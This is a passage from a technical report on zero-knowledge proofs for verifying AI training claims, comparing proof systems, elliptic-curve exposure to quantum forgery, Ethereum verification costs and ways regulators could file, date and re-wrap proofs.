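| Mathematical assumption | Shor's algorithm against pairings | Replace the outer proof system | Yes, if the inner proof is hash-based |

Developers can patch the program and the protocol, but no patch makes discrete logarithms hard for a quantum computer.

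### A program that counts training compute

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a training run stayed below a compute limit. The checking program reads a private log of the run, repeats each step, adds up the arithmetic operations and compares the total with the limit. If the program carries out steps with an unrecognised type code but doesn't count them, the developer can hide most of the run, as Ryan hid his Toffoli gates. Anyone who read the log would notice the strange codes, but reviewers see only the program, so they have to consider every input a dishonest developer might give it.

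Another program might hash each training document and confirm that none of the hashes is on a list of excluded books. If the program hashes one copy of the data but trains on another, the check proves nothing about the training. Even a program without bugs could mislead people, because adding a single space to a book changes its hash and lets the altered book pass. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't establish whether the model was trained on a publisher's book.

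Tests of the finished model raise the same problem as Google's 9,024 inputs. If the program picks test questions from a hash of the weights, a developer can change one weight slightly, get new questions and repeat until the model does well. An auditor could prevent this by choosing the questions after the developer has committed to the weights.

Trail of Bits found Google's errors only because Google had published its simulator and detailed instructions for making proofs. A developer can publish its checking program in the same way while keeping the weights and data secret. If the developer also withholds the program, outsiders have little chance of finding such errors.

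### Where the analogy stops

Google only had to show that a circuit exists, so it didn't matter how the team found it. A claim about AI training, however, is about a past event. The developer also has to link the proof to the model customers use, and a proof about one training run doesn't rule out further training afterwards.

Google's claim also had an exact test, since two curve points have only one correct sum. Hashes and operation counts can be checked exactly too, but no formula defines a property such as "the harmful documents were removed". Someone has to turn it into a rule that a program can check, and people can reasonably disagree about the rule.

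Schrottenloher could rebuild something equivalent to Google's circuits from published ideas, but nobody can work out that way which books a company used for training, so the proof might always be the only evidence for a training claim. Errors could also be harder to correct, because a developer who had deleted the training data or the log couldn't prove the claim again, whereas Google still had its circuits when it needed new proofs.

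A quantum computer would also do less harm to Google's claim than to a proof about AI training. Anyone able to forge Google's proof would already have the kind of machine Google warned about, and by then the estimate would hardly matter. A court, however, could still need to know which books a developer had used to train a model.

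## Where pairings enter proofs about AI training

Most proof systems designed for AI training use elliptic curves inside the proof itself, so leaving out the Groth16 wrapper would produce a larger proof that a quantum computer could still forge. A general zkVM can avoid curves until its last stage, but it is far too slow to repeat the training of a large model.

### Three kinds of claim

The most demanding claims cover every update step. In each step, the model makes predictions on a batch of examples (the forward pass), then the software calculates how each weight contributed to the errors (the backward pass) and adjusts the weights. A proof covering every step shows that the committed model came from the declared procedure and data, but proving time grows with the number of steps.

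Other proofs certify only a property of the run. Differentially private training, for example, limits how much any one example can influence the model. The trainer computes each example's gradient, which is a list of suggested changes to the weights, and shrinks it if its length exceeds a set limit. If the limit is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The trainer then adds random noise. The VeriDP system proves that the trainer shrank the gradients and added the declared noise. Xia and colleagues report proving times of 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core, for models of up to 11.2 million parameters.

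The claims that take the least computation to prove concern only the finished model. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a checkpoint before an auditor chooses the test data, then proves the checkpoint's score on that data. The auditor can ask for the average prediction error on medical text, the gap in error between two groups, or the error on a single passage, where an unusually low figure suggests that the model memorised it. Proving time doesn't depend on how long training took. However, a good score on medical text doesn't reveal which books the developer trained on, so a claim that certain books were excluded needs a proof about the training run itself.

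A proof of every training step usually reveals the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the public verification algorithm encodes this procedure, which companies often treat as a trade secret.

### Checking a long sum without repeating it

Training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Many provers for large models use *sumcheck*, a protocol for checking a claimed total without adding up the terms again. For example, a prover might commit to the table 1, 2, 3, 4 and use sumcheck to show that its entries total 10.

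1. The prover labels the entries with two bits, x and y, and finds the polynomial T(x, y) = 1 + x + 2y, which takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the four combinations of bits.
2. The prover adds up over y and sends T(x, 0) + T(x, 1) = 4 + 2x. At x = 0 and x = 1 this gives 4 and 6, which the verifier checks against the total of 10.
3. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, where 4 + 2x is 14. The prover sends T(5, y) = 6 + 2y, and the verifier checks that 6 + 8 = 14.
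4. The verifier picks a random y, say 3, where 6 + 2y is 12. The prover opens the commitment to show that T(5, 3) really is 12.

A cheat who claims a total of 11 can pass steps 2 and 3 by sending 4 + 3x and then 8 + 3y. But the cheat would then have to show that T(5, 3) is 17, and the commitment opens to 12. Catching the cheat therefore depends on the opening in step 4.

Sumcheck needs only 30 rounds for a table with a billion entries. It also reduces the prover's computation. Multiplying a 2,048 × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 4,096 one takes 34 billion multiply-adds. Given the result, a sumcheck prover uses random weights to combine the rows of the first matrix and the columns of the second. This takes about 25 million multiply-adds and leaves a sum of only 4,096 products to check.

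Sumcheck works without elliptic curves. The commitment that the prover opens at the end can use curves or hashes, and this choice largely determines whether the proof would be secure against a quantum computer.

### What the training-proof systems have achieved

Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues describe in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), proves training one iteration at a time, so the developer doesn't have to fix the number of iterations in advance. According to Liang and colleagues, proving one iteration takes 882 seconds for an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 iterations would take 102 days.

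Later systems reached larger models by proving less. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and trains small matrices beside them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, a rank-8 adapter has about 66,000 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million. *VeriLoRA* (Xia et al., 2025) presents proofs of the forward pass, backward pass and update for this kind of fine-tuning. It reports proving times of 122 to 249 seconds per step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving one step of a 7-billion-parameter model allocates 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte card only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

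*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also restricts training to adapters, but merges the steps into one proof for the whole run. The reported proving time per step, with 2,048 tokens, is 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. One pass over the 200,000 training examples, in batches of 64, takes 3,125 steps, or about 15 hours of proving at rank 8. The system also proves that the data stays within set limits, such as a cap on the share of medical examples.

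These results are hard to assess because Akgül and colleagues don't clearly identify the proof system. They say only that their software plugs into a "modern SNARK/STARK stack", and they report figures for a SNARK version and a STARK version. Xia and colleagues list the model size as unreported. Akgül and colleagues also put a step at a few million constraints for moderate sequence lengths. But with 2,048 tokens and a layer 4,096 numbers wide, applying just the first matrix of one rank-8 adapter takes 67 million multiply–adds, so the proof would need a shortcut such as sumcheck, or a much smaller model.

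Liang and colleagues report the fastest proofs for large models, but these proofs cover only a forward pass on the auditor's data. Proving a 512-token test takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for 13 billion. The researchers timed the main operations separately on synthetic numbers and added up the results instead of running a complete audit, so a full system could be slower.

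| System | Model | Proving time | Verification time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 10.1 million parameters | 882 s per step, plus 218 s to commit | 130 ms | 1.63 MB |
| VeriLoRA | 3–13 billion, adapters only | 122–249 s per step, plus 156–554 s to commit | Not listed by Xia and colleagues | Not listed by Xia and colleagues |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Not named, adapters only | 16.8–31.2 s per step | 169–181 ms for the whole run | 4.1–5.7 MB for the whole run |
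| zkLLMPoT | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s per audit, plus 138–206 s to commit | Under 0.5 s | 17–20 MiB |

All the listed proofs are thousands of times larger than a Groth16 proof, so these researchers evidently didn't consider a few hundred bytes essential.

### Four places for a curve

A proof about training can depend on elliptic curves in four places:

- the proof system's own commitments to intermediate values, such as the output of each layer;
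- the commitment to the dataset or the weights, which the developer may publish long before making a proof;
- the recursion that merges many proofs into one;
- the final wrapper.

Removing the wrapper makes the proof quantum-safe only if none of the other three depends on curves. zkLLMPoT has no wrapper and uses no pairings, but it still depends on curves because it commits to weights with *Pedersen commitments*, each of which hides a row of numbers in a single curve point. To compute each commitment, the system multiplies each number in the row by its own fixed base point and adds the results, plus a random multiple of one more point to keep the row secret.

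Suppose the row is (3, 5) and the random multiplier is 2. If the second base point is 7 times the first and the extra point is 10 times the first, the commitment is 58 times the first, because 3 + 5 × 7 + 2 × 10 = 58. Nobody is supposed to know the 7 or the 10. A developer who learned both could replace the row with (4, 2) and the multiplier with 4, since 4 + 2 × 7 + 4 × 10 is also 58. A developer who learned only the 10 could still change the first number to 13 and the multiplier to 1, since 13 + 5 × 7 + 1 × 10 is also 58.

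One run of Shor's algorithm could reveal that 10. The developer could then commit to a checkpoint, see the auditor's questions, and "open" the commitment to different weights, which committing first is meant to prevent. Liang and colleagues calculate about 127 bits of security, but this figure assumes that discrete logarithms are hard to compute. The weights would still stay secret, because the random multiplier makes every possible row equally consistent with the commitment.

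The other common curve-based commitment is KZG, the pairing-based scheme used in PLONK. KZG fails in the same way if the developer learns τ, the secret from the setup.

| System | Proof's own commitments | Data or weights | Recursion | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Not listed in Liang and colleagues' comparison | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| VeriLoRA | Probably curve-based | Probably curve-based | None for a single step | None reported |
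| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, SNARK version | Not named; curve operations in the prover | Merkle tree for examples; Pedersen or KZG for data quotas | Pair of elliptic curves | None reported |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, STARK version | Hash-based | Merkle tree for examples; Pedersen or KZG for data quotas | STARK-based | None reported |
| zkLLMPoT | Pedersen on the BLS12-381 curve | Pedersen on BLS12-381 | None | None |
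| VRMaaS | KZG on BN254 | KZG on BN254 | None | Groth16, for some checks only |
| General zkVM | Hash-based | Chosen by the programmer | STARK-based | Groth16 or PLONK, optional |

The entry for VeriLoRA is inferred from Xia and colleagues, who place it among the sumcheck systems. They say these systems use commitments such as Hyrax, the Pedersen-based layout in zkLLMPoT, or a variant of KZG.

The STARK version of Verifiable Fine-Tuning may still rely on elliptic curves, even though it looks quantum-safe. Akgül and colleagues commit to the training examples with a Merkle tree, but they describe Pedersen or KZG commitments for the counters that track how many examples of each type the run used. If the STARK version keeps those commitments, a developer could use a quantum computer to fake compliance with a quota, such as a limit on medical data, even though the STARK itself is sound.

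Old commitments are also harder to replace than old proofs, because a new commitment doesn't show what data the developer had when it published the old one. The developer could solve this by also publishing a SHA-256 commitment and a proof that both commitments are to the same data, but it would have to do so while the curve-based commitment is still secure.

### VRMaaS: a wrapper that checks only part of the proof

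A *reward model* scores another model's responses, and developers use the scores to train that model to give better answers. A company can buy these scores from an outside provider, but the provider might save money by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a service that attaches a proof to every score.

The full proof links the score to a particular request, a committed set of weights and a declared numerical format. In tests with reward models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the proof took 50 to 206 seconds to make and 2 to 5 seconds to check. In the slowest case, linking the computation to the committed weights took 155 of the 206 seconds. The proof starts from the numbers that enter the model's first layer, so it doesn't show that the provider converted the customer's text into those numbers correctly.

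Without these links, a valid proof can easily be attached to the wrong claim. For comparison, Liao and colleagues built a simpler system that proved a model's computation and wrapped the result in Groth16. Its verifier still accepted the proof when they substituted a different request, model commitment, configuration, verifier or task order, or when they reused an old proof. A small version of VRMaaS with all the links rejected the proof in every case.

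VRMaaS also offers a Groth16 proof for blockchain contracts. It takes 164 bytes and about 217,000 gas to verify, so it looks much like a wrapped zkVM proof. But SP1 and RISC Zero use circuits that run the whole STARK verifier, while the VRMaaS circuit checks only:

- some of the folding steps that reduce claims about large tables to smaller ones;
- part of the sumcheck data;
- that a reward value in the private data equals the public score;
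- that private copies of the request number, weight commitment, configuration and task-order hash match the public ones.

The circuit doesn't verify the complete proof or link its private numbers to the openings of the weight commitment. This is like checking steps 2 and 3 of the sumcheck example but skipping step 4, so the false total of 11 would pass.

Someone who sees only the wrapped proof can conclude that its maker knew private numbers that pass these selected checks, and that nobody can reuse the proof for a different score or request. They can't conclude that the committed model produced the score, or even that any reward model ran. Liao and colleagues state this limit in their theorem about the wrapper and tell users to rely on an auditor's check of the full proof before acting on the wrapped one. If readers trust the auditor, the auditor's signed statement would be better evidence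 than the Groth16 proof alone.

The full proof and the weight commitment both use KZG on BN254, so the auditor depends on the same curve as the blockchain contract. Dropping this wrapper therefore wouldn't protect the auditor from quantum forgery.

### How long a general zkVM would take

A general zkVM that stops before the wrapper avoids curves, but its drawback for AI is speed.

A forward pass uses each weight about once per token. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a text of 2,048 tokens, this makes

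7 × 10⁹ × 2,048 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹³ multiply–adds.

Suppose a group of machines can prove 10 million processor cycles a second and the program does one multiply–add per cycle. The proof would take 1.4 million seconds, or about 17 days. The backward pass needs roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so proving a training step on this one text would take about 50 days. Proving fine-tuning on 1,000 such texts would take more than 130 years.

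One multiply–add per cycle is optimistic, because AI chips use floating-point numbers, which a simple RISC-V processor has to handle in software. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) estimates about 1,000 cycles per multiply–add. At that rate, the 17 days become 45 years.

Specialised provers are much faster. According to Xia and colleagues, zkLLM, a sumcheck-based system for proving a language model's output, took 803 seconds for a 2,048-token pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. That is 33 billion multiply–adds a second on one graphics card, or 3,300 times the assumed zkVM rate. Xia and colleagues also cite the company Attestable, which reports proving 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. Both systems prove only forward passes, but they show how much faster a prover can be when it doesn't treat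 each multiplication as a separate instruction.

### Claims that a zkVM can carry now

A general zkVM is practical for claims about the records of a training run if the program doesn't have to run a large model. For example, it can hash every document in a dataset and confirm that none of the hashes is on a list of excluded books. At 100 cycles per byte, hashing a gigabyte would take under three hours at the assumed rate. A terabyte would take 116 days on the same machines, but a developer could divide the files among many groups of machines.

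A zkVM can also add up the operations in a training log, check licence labels, confirm signatures from data suppliers or calculate a test score from recorded answers. These proofs cover only the committed files. They don't show how the developer used the files or which model gave the answers.

Training a small model inside a zkVM is feasible too. Training a classifier with 100,000 weights for one epoch on 10,000 examples takes about 3 billion multiply–adds, including the backward pass. That would take five minutes at one multiply–add per cycle, or three and a half days with floating-point arithmetic in software. A developer might use this to prove how a filter that removes harmful documents was trained.

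For claims about a large model, a zkVM could run the verifier of a specialised proof and combine the result with a check of the dataset. This looks feasible, since Liang and colleagues report verification in under half a second on a server. The combined claim would still depend on the curves in the specialised proof, even if the zkVM's output were a STARK. A developer currently needs a specialised system to prove every update of a model with billions of parameters, and the published systems at that scale cover only adapters.

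### Proving a sample of the training steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose using a zkVM for much larger models by checking a random sample of the arithmetic. Their design covers the initial training of ordinary dense language models.

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the training procedure, the dataset and the initial weights.
2. During training, the graphics cards compute Merkle roots for six tables of numbers in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes the roots. A separate device hashes the network traffic between machines, so the developer can't simply invent a consistent set of records.
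3. After the developer can no longer change these records, an auditor picks a step and some random entries in its tables.
4. The developer reruns the step from stored weights. A zkVM checks the chosen entries against the Merkle roots and recomputes them.

The default sample is 4,605 entries per table. If 1% of a table is wrong, the probability that all the sampled entries are correct is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. The same sample would almost always miss a single wrong entry in a large table.

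Existing proof systems convert a model's numbers to fixed-point integers, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the graphics cards performed. In VRMaaS, for example, the fixed-point version and the ordinary model agreed on which of two responses was better in 93.5 to 99% of comparisons. In their proposal, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this difference for inference but not for training, where the proof is meant to show what the hardware actually did.

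Sumcheck doesn't work directly on floating-point sums because rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The researchers therefore favour a general zkVM with special circuits for floating-point operations. They estimate that one multiply–add would need about 90 constraints.

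The design uses RISC Zero as its reference zkVM but doesn't depend on it. The zkVM would merge the proofs for individual layers into a STARK of about 200 kilobytes, which an auditor could check on a laptop in milliseconds. The data and weight commitments use Merkle trees, so the design doesn't need pairings in any of the four places. It relies on digital signatures from the auditor and, in one version, from network cards, which would also have to be quantum-safe.

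The design also keeps the model's architecture private. The public program reads a secret description of the training procedure and checks that it matches the published hash, so outsiders learn little more than the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

For a model with 405 billion parameters, the team estimates that a sampled proof of one full step would take seven hours on 1,024 graphics cards and cost about $14,000. This assumes a step of 2,048 tokens, but large training runs combine many pieces of that size in each step. For a run of 100,000 steps, the team suggests 10 full-step proofs and thousands of smaller checks, at a total cost of about $326,000. Changes to the training process would add 2 to 10% to a $100 million budget, mainly because the graphics cards would have to produce exactly the same result each time.

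Most of these figures are projections, but the team did measure a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2% from making training repeatable, for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight graphics cards. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving a backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic, which they say nobody has done for a model with even a million parameters. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, makes evaluation on isolated computers the tentative first choice and zero-knowledge proofs "tentative plan B", in case they mature.

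Sampling suits a limit on training compute much better than a claim about a few documents. The EU's AI Act, for example, has a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations. A developer who secretly trained on twice the declared data would have to use undeclared examples in half the steps. Seven random checks of the input data would catch this with probability 1 − 2⁻⁷, or about 99%, and the network device would detect any extra steps. But if a developer used an excluded book in one of 100,000 steps, ten full-step proofs would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including that step. For a 99% chance of catching it, the auditor would have to check the input data of 99,000 steps.

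## Whether a training claim needs so small a proof, and how to keep the larger one

A wrapped proof is only a few hundred bytes long because blockchain users pay for every byte a contract reads. Most people checking a training claim would use an ordinary computer. They could download RISC Zero's roughly 200-kilobyte inner proof and check it in a fraction of a second, so wrapping it saves them almost nothing. If the inner proof doesn't reveal the developer's secrets, they could also keep it in case a quantum computer makes the wrapped one worthless.

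### What a larger proof costs on Ethereum

A contract needs to check a training claim itself only when something should follow automatically, such as a payment to whoever fine-tuned a model as agreed. According to the formula in *EIP-7976*, a proposal to raise data prices, Ethereum charges a transaction that runs this check 21,000 gas plus the larger of two amounts: a standard price for the data plus the gas for the computation, or a minimum price for the data alone.

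Ethereum currently charges a transaction 16 gas for each non-zero byte of data plus the gas used for computation, or 40 gas for each non-zero byte if that total is higher. Proof data looks random, so nearly all its bytes are non-zero. A 200-kilobyte proof therefore costs at least about 8 million gas. The standard charge for its data is 3.2 million, so the contract can use up to 4.8 million gas checking the proof before the total rises. A 260-byte Groth16 proof costs about 270,000 gas, one thirtieth as much, and most of that is for computation.

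Both proofs are cheap at present. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* gives a median gas price of 0.062 gwei (billionths of an ether) on 26 November 2026, with ether at $1,692. At those prices, the large proof costs 84 cents and the small one 3 cents. Fees can rise quickly, though, and at 20 gwei the proofs would cost $271 and $9.

Transaction size limits are a bigger obstacle. Reth, a program for running Ethereum nodes, by default rejects transactions over 128 KiB (131,072 bytes) from the public queue of waiting transactions. Flashbots' *Large transaction allowlist* describes how users can avoid this limit by sending "bundles" that skip the queue, but the company's ordinary connection accepts transactions over 128 kilobytes only for contracts on an approved list.

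Ethereum also caps the gas for a single transaction at 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million (Wahrstätter, 2025, *Fusaka Update*). Planned price rises would bring a 200-kilobyte proof closer to that cap. *EIP-8007* lists a minimum of 64 gas per byte for Glamsterdam, the next major upgrade (Silva and Dietrichs, 2025), and *EIP-8311* proposes raising that minimum to 96 (Silva and Wahrstätter, 2026). Glamsterdam is due on a test network on 15 December, so the main network still charges the old price (Chowdhary, 2026, *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*).

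| Minimum price per non-zero byte | Status | Gas for a 200 kB proof | Largest proof under the gas cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 gas | In force | 8.0 million | About 419 kB |
| 64 gas | Planned for Glamsterdam | 12.8 million | About 262 kB |
| 96 gas | Draft proposal | 19.2 million, above the cap | About 175 kB |

A 6-megabyte proof is far too large at any of these prices. A developer could split the proof across several transactions, but the contract would have to store partial results between them, which costs more gas.

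*Native proof verification*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would let Ethereum's node software check proofs outside contracts. Each proof could be up to 400 KiB, which is enough for RISC Zero's inner proof but not for SP1's 1.3-megabyte one. Nodes would discard each proof after checking it, so anyone who wanted to examine it years later would need their own copy.

### Regulators, inspectors and the public

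A regulator has no such limits. Suppose 10,000 developers each file one proof. The checking times below assume that a single machine checks the proofs one at a time, taking about 10 milliseconds for a SNARK, 24 milliseconds for an inner proof and 2.4 seconds for a 6-megabyte proof.

| Proof in each filing | Storage for 10,000 filings | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| Groth16, 260 bytes | 2.6 MB | Under 2 minutes |
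| RISC Zero's inner proof, 200 kB | 2 GB | 4 minutes |
| Larger hash-based proof, 6 MB | 60 GB | About 7 hours |

Even the largest collection fits on a memory card. Size would matter more if a company attached a proof to every chatbot answer. A billion answers a day would produce 200 terabytes of inner proofs, or 260 gigabytes of wrapped ones. But a developer makes a training claim once per model, and the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model already take 14 gigabytes.

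Checking time could be a constraint for a regulator. In Xia and colleagues' tests, VeriLoRA's verifier took about 40 seconds to check one step of a 7-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens. Checking a fine-tuning run of 3,125 steps this way would take more than 34 hours. Recursion solves this by merging the proofs into one, and it doesn't require a final pairing-based stage.

A treaty inspector might carry an offline device and refuse to connect a memory stick from the host country, in case it contained malware. The device could instead use a camera to read the proof from a screen. A QR code holds at most 2,953 bytes, so a wrapped proof fits in one code, a 200-kilobyte proof takes 68, and a 6.25-megabyte proof takes more than 2,100. At five codes a second, the device would read the 200-kilobyte proof in 14 seconds and the 6.25-megabyte proof in 7 minutes. The wait would be inconvenient,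 but an inspector who has travelled to another country could spare the time.

The inspector is also most at risk from a forged proof. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that treaty verification doesn't need tamper-proof equipment, as long as tampering leaves traces. A Groth16 forgery leaves none, because it has the same distribution as an honest proof. The inspected party would be a state, which might secretly build a quantum computer that could forge proofs.

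Timing makes this worse. Ansari places cryptographic proof of training among the mechanisms that treaties need most and that are least mature. He estimates that research will take 18 months to 4 years and widespread deployment another 4 years. Counting from the paper's date of April 2026, inspectors would start to rely on such proofs between late 2031 and 2034.

A member of the public with a 10-megabit-per-second connection could download an inner proof in less than a fifth of a second and a 6.25-megabyte proof in 5 seconds. Installing the right verifier and working out which program the proof covers would be harder, and a smaller proof wouldn't make either easier.

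### Measurements on one neural-network block

The inner proof from a zkVM is only 200 kilobytes because recursion has already compressed it. Specialised AI provers usually stop before this compression, so replacing their elliptic curves with hashes has a more noticeable effect on proof size. In November 2026, Xia and colleagues measured that effect on one transformer block, the unit a language model repeats in every layer. They ran a prover called Expander on an ordinary processor with three interchangeable commitment schemes.

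| Commitment scheme | Proof size | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyrax (elliptic curve) | 939 kB | 13.5 s | 5.8 s |
| KZG (pairings) | 877 kB | 14.2 s | 6.1 s |
| Orion (hashes) | 6.25 MB | 9.3 s | 2.4 s |

The hash-based proof was about seven times as large, but the verifier checked it in less than half the time. (The paper's text gives 6.56 megabytes for the same proof, apparently because the table counts in units of 1,024.) A regulator would probably prefer the larger proof even if quantum computers were not a concern.

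The measurements don't isolate the effect of the commitment scheme, because the elliptic-curve versions used the 254-bit BN254 field and the hash-based version used a 31-bit field. The smaller field probably explains most of the difference in proving time, because committing and opening took less than 0.8 seconds under every scheme (at most 5.5% of proving time), while the hash-based prover finished more than 4 seconds sooner. The researchers don't give a similar breakdown for checking, so the cause of the difference in checking time is less clear.

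Proving a 32-block model one block at a time would take about 200 megabytes of hash-based proofs, or 28 megabytes with KZG. Ten thousand such hash-based filings would total 2 terabytes and still fit on one hard drive.

A hash-based prover that can handle such a model is hard to find. Xia and colleagues found none that proves a large language model from end to end. They also confirm that VeriLoRA uses Hyrax-style commitments on the BLS12-381 elliptic curve, so a developer who keeps its full proof gains no protection from quantum forgery. The same is true of DeepProve, another prover they tested, because its proofs, which take 13 to 18 megabytes, depend on the BN254 curve.

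### Filing the inner proof

If the inner proof comes from a zkVM and contains no curve-based proofs or commitments, a developer can use the wrapped proof where size matters and also give the regulator the inner one. The regulator should check the inner proof when it arrives, because the wrapped proof's public inputs identify the program and its output but not the particular STARK inside. Without that check, a developer could file a valid wrapped proof with a corrupted inner file, and nobody would notice until the inner proof was needed.

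The archive also has to include the compiled checking program and the exact version of the verifier. *Native proof verification* explains that RISC Zero identifies a program by a hash of its compiled bytes and of RISC Zero's own kernel. A compiler update can change that hash even when the source code stays the same. SP1's identifiers can change too, although a reply in the same discussion says they normally stay the same across updates within a major version. So an auditor who recompiled the source in 2040 might get an identifier that didn't match the archived proof.

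Filing the STARK proof requires trusting the regulator to keep the files safe and available, but not trusting its judgement, because anyone with a copy can repeat the check. If someone breaks BN254, the claim remains supported even if the proof has no reliable date, because breaking the curve doesn't help anyone forge a STARK.

### Publishing a dated hash

A developer who doesn't want to hand over the inner proof can publish its 32-byte SHA-256 hash and reveal the proof later if there is a dispute. A regulator could also cover 10,000 filings with one hash by putting them in a Merkle tree and publishing only the root. Each developer would keep a path of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, to show that its filing belongs to the tree. Writing the root to Ethereum would take about 22,000 gas, or a quarter of a cent at the November prices.

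The hash shows that the file existed on that date, but not that it contained a valid proof or that the developer kept it. Readers have to trust the source of the date and rely on the developer to keep the file. A rule could treat the claim as unproven if the developer can't produce the proof.

If someone breaks the curve after that date, the developer can reveal the STARK and anyone can check it. A developer who kept only the wrapped proof would need reliable dates for both the proof and its verification key. A date also protects against flaws discovered later in the STARK proof system. If researchers find a serious one in 2035, a proof whose hash dates from 2026 is still good evidence, unless somebody knew of the flaw in 2026.

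The developer should add a 32-byte random number to the file before hashing it, and keep that number with the proof. Without the number, an observer could test guesses about the inputs against the published hash if the prover uses no randomness.

### Wrapping the proof again later

Anyone who holds the inner proof can wrap it again in a newer system by proving that the old STARK verifier, which is a program, accepted a proof file. If the developer published a dated hash of that file in 2026, the new proof can also show that the file matches the hash. Nobody has to repeat the training or see the weights and data again, so this works even if the developer has gone out of business.

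Readers then have to rely on the new proof system as well as the old STARK. They also have to check that the new program reproduces the old verifier exactly and has the right list of permitted recursion programs built in. Re-wrapping can't strengthen the inner proof, so a STARK with 96 bits of security still has 96 bits inside a wrapper designed for 128.

A saved STARK proof can still be re-wrapped after BN254 is broken. Re-wrapping the Groth16 proof is useful only before the break. Afterwards, a new proof that the old Groth16 verifier accepted a proof shows very little, because that verifier also accepts forgeries.

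### Running two verifiers until an end date

During a change of proof systems, a regulator could ask each developer for both a wrapped proof and a hash-based proof of the same claim. The effect depends on the acceptance rule. If either proof is enough, developers can switch gradually, but, as Ivezic advises, this period has to end before the pairing-based cryptography is broken.

If the regulator requires both proofs, a forger has to defeat both systems. The pairing-based verifier guards against programming errors in the newer hash-based verifier, which guards against quantum computers. Once someone breaks the curve, only the hash-based verifier still protects against forgery. But developers must produce both proofs, and an honest developer fails verification if either system breaks down.

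The two verifiers also need to depend on different assumptions. Taiko, a blockchain system built on Ethereum, requires one proof from Intel's SGX secure hardware and another from either SP1 or RISC Zero. *Native proof verification* uses Taiko as an example of how complicated such arrangements become. Taiko's SP1 and RISC Zero proofs are both pairing-based proofs on BN254, so a quantum computer would break either one.

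Running both verifiers requires trusting the regulator to switch off the old one on time. Ivezic uses the hash function SHA-1 to show how slowly old cryptography can be retired. The US standards agency NIST began phasing it out for digital signatures in 2011, with changes due by the end of 2013. Researchers published the first collision in 2017, and some systems kept supporting SHA-1 for years because other systems depended on it.

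Regulators could take an end date for accepting pairing-based proofs from existing plans. A NIST draft would disallow quantum-vulnerable public-key algorithms after 2035, and the EU's roadmap sets a 2030 deadline for high-risk systems. Neither date binds an Ethereum contract, but a regulator can refuse filings that still use these proofs.

### A signed result

The regulator could also appoint an organization, such as an auditing firm, to check the inner proof and sign a short statement. The statement should include the hashes of the program and its output, the version of the verifier software, the date and the result. Readers would then only need to check the signature.

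The signature must also resist quantum attack. ML-DSA, a lattice-based standard, has signatures as small as 2,420 bytes. SLH-DSA, which relies only on hash functions, as a STARK does, has signatures as small as 7,856 bytes. Both kinds of signature are larger than a Groth16 proof but fit easily on a web page or in a court file.

This arrangement requires the most additional trust, because readers have to believe that the auditor did the check honestly and kept the signing key safe. A developer who turned to cryptographic proofs to avoid depending on an auditor's word would be depending on it again. Requiring signatures from two or three auditors, or keeping the inner proof so that another firm can repeat the check, reduces the dependence on any one auditor.

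An auditor's signed statement keeps its value if someone breaks BN254 later, even if the auditor checked only the wrapped proof, as long as nobody could forge one at the time. But if someone breaks BN254 secretly, an auditor who still checks only wrapped proofs could sign forgeries without knowing it. Auditors should therefore check the inner proof from the start.

### When filing the proof reveals the data

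All five arrangements require somebody to keep or check a STARK, and a STARK may reveal something about the developer's private inputs. SP1's STARKs aren't zero-knowledge, so a developer who files a compressed SP1 proof has to treat the filing as disclosing information about those inputs.

A STARK can leak secret values through the points it opens, and adding random values prevents this. Suppose a column contains one secret value, 5, at position 0, and one random value, 8, at position 1. The polynomial through them is P(x) = 5 + 3x. A verifier who opens it at x = 2 gets 11 but learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret would give 11 with exactly one random value. If the verifier also opens it at x = 3 and gets 14, the two points determine the line, and the verifier can calculate the secret, P(0) = 5. To stay private, a column needs at least as many random entries as the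 number of points the proof opens.

Without random entries, each opening reveals one equation about the column. A single proof with 100 openings therefore reveals little about a column of 4,096 weights. But a developer might file a separate first-stage proof for each training step, with the same column of frozen weights in every proof. With a blow-up factor of 2, fewer than 60 of these proofs would open enough different points for an observer to reconstruct all 4,096 weights.

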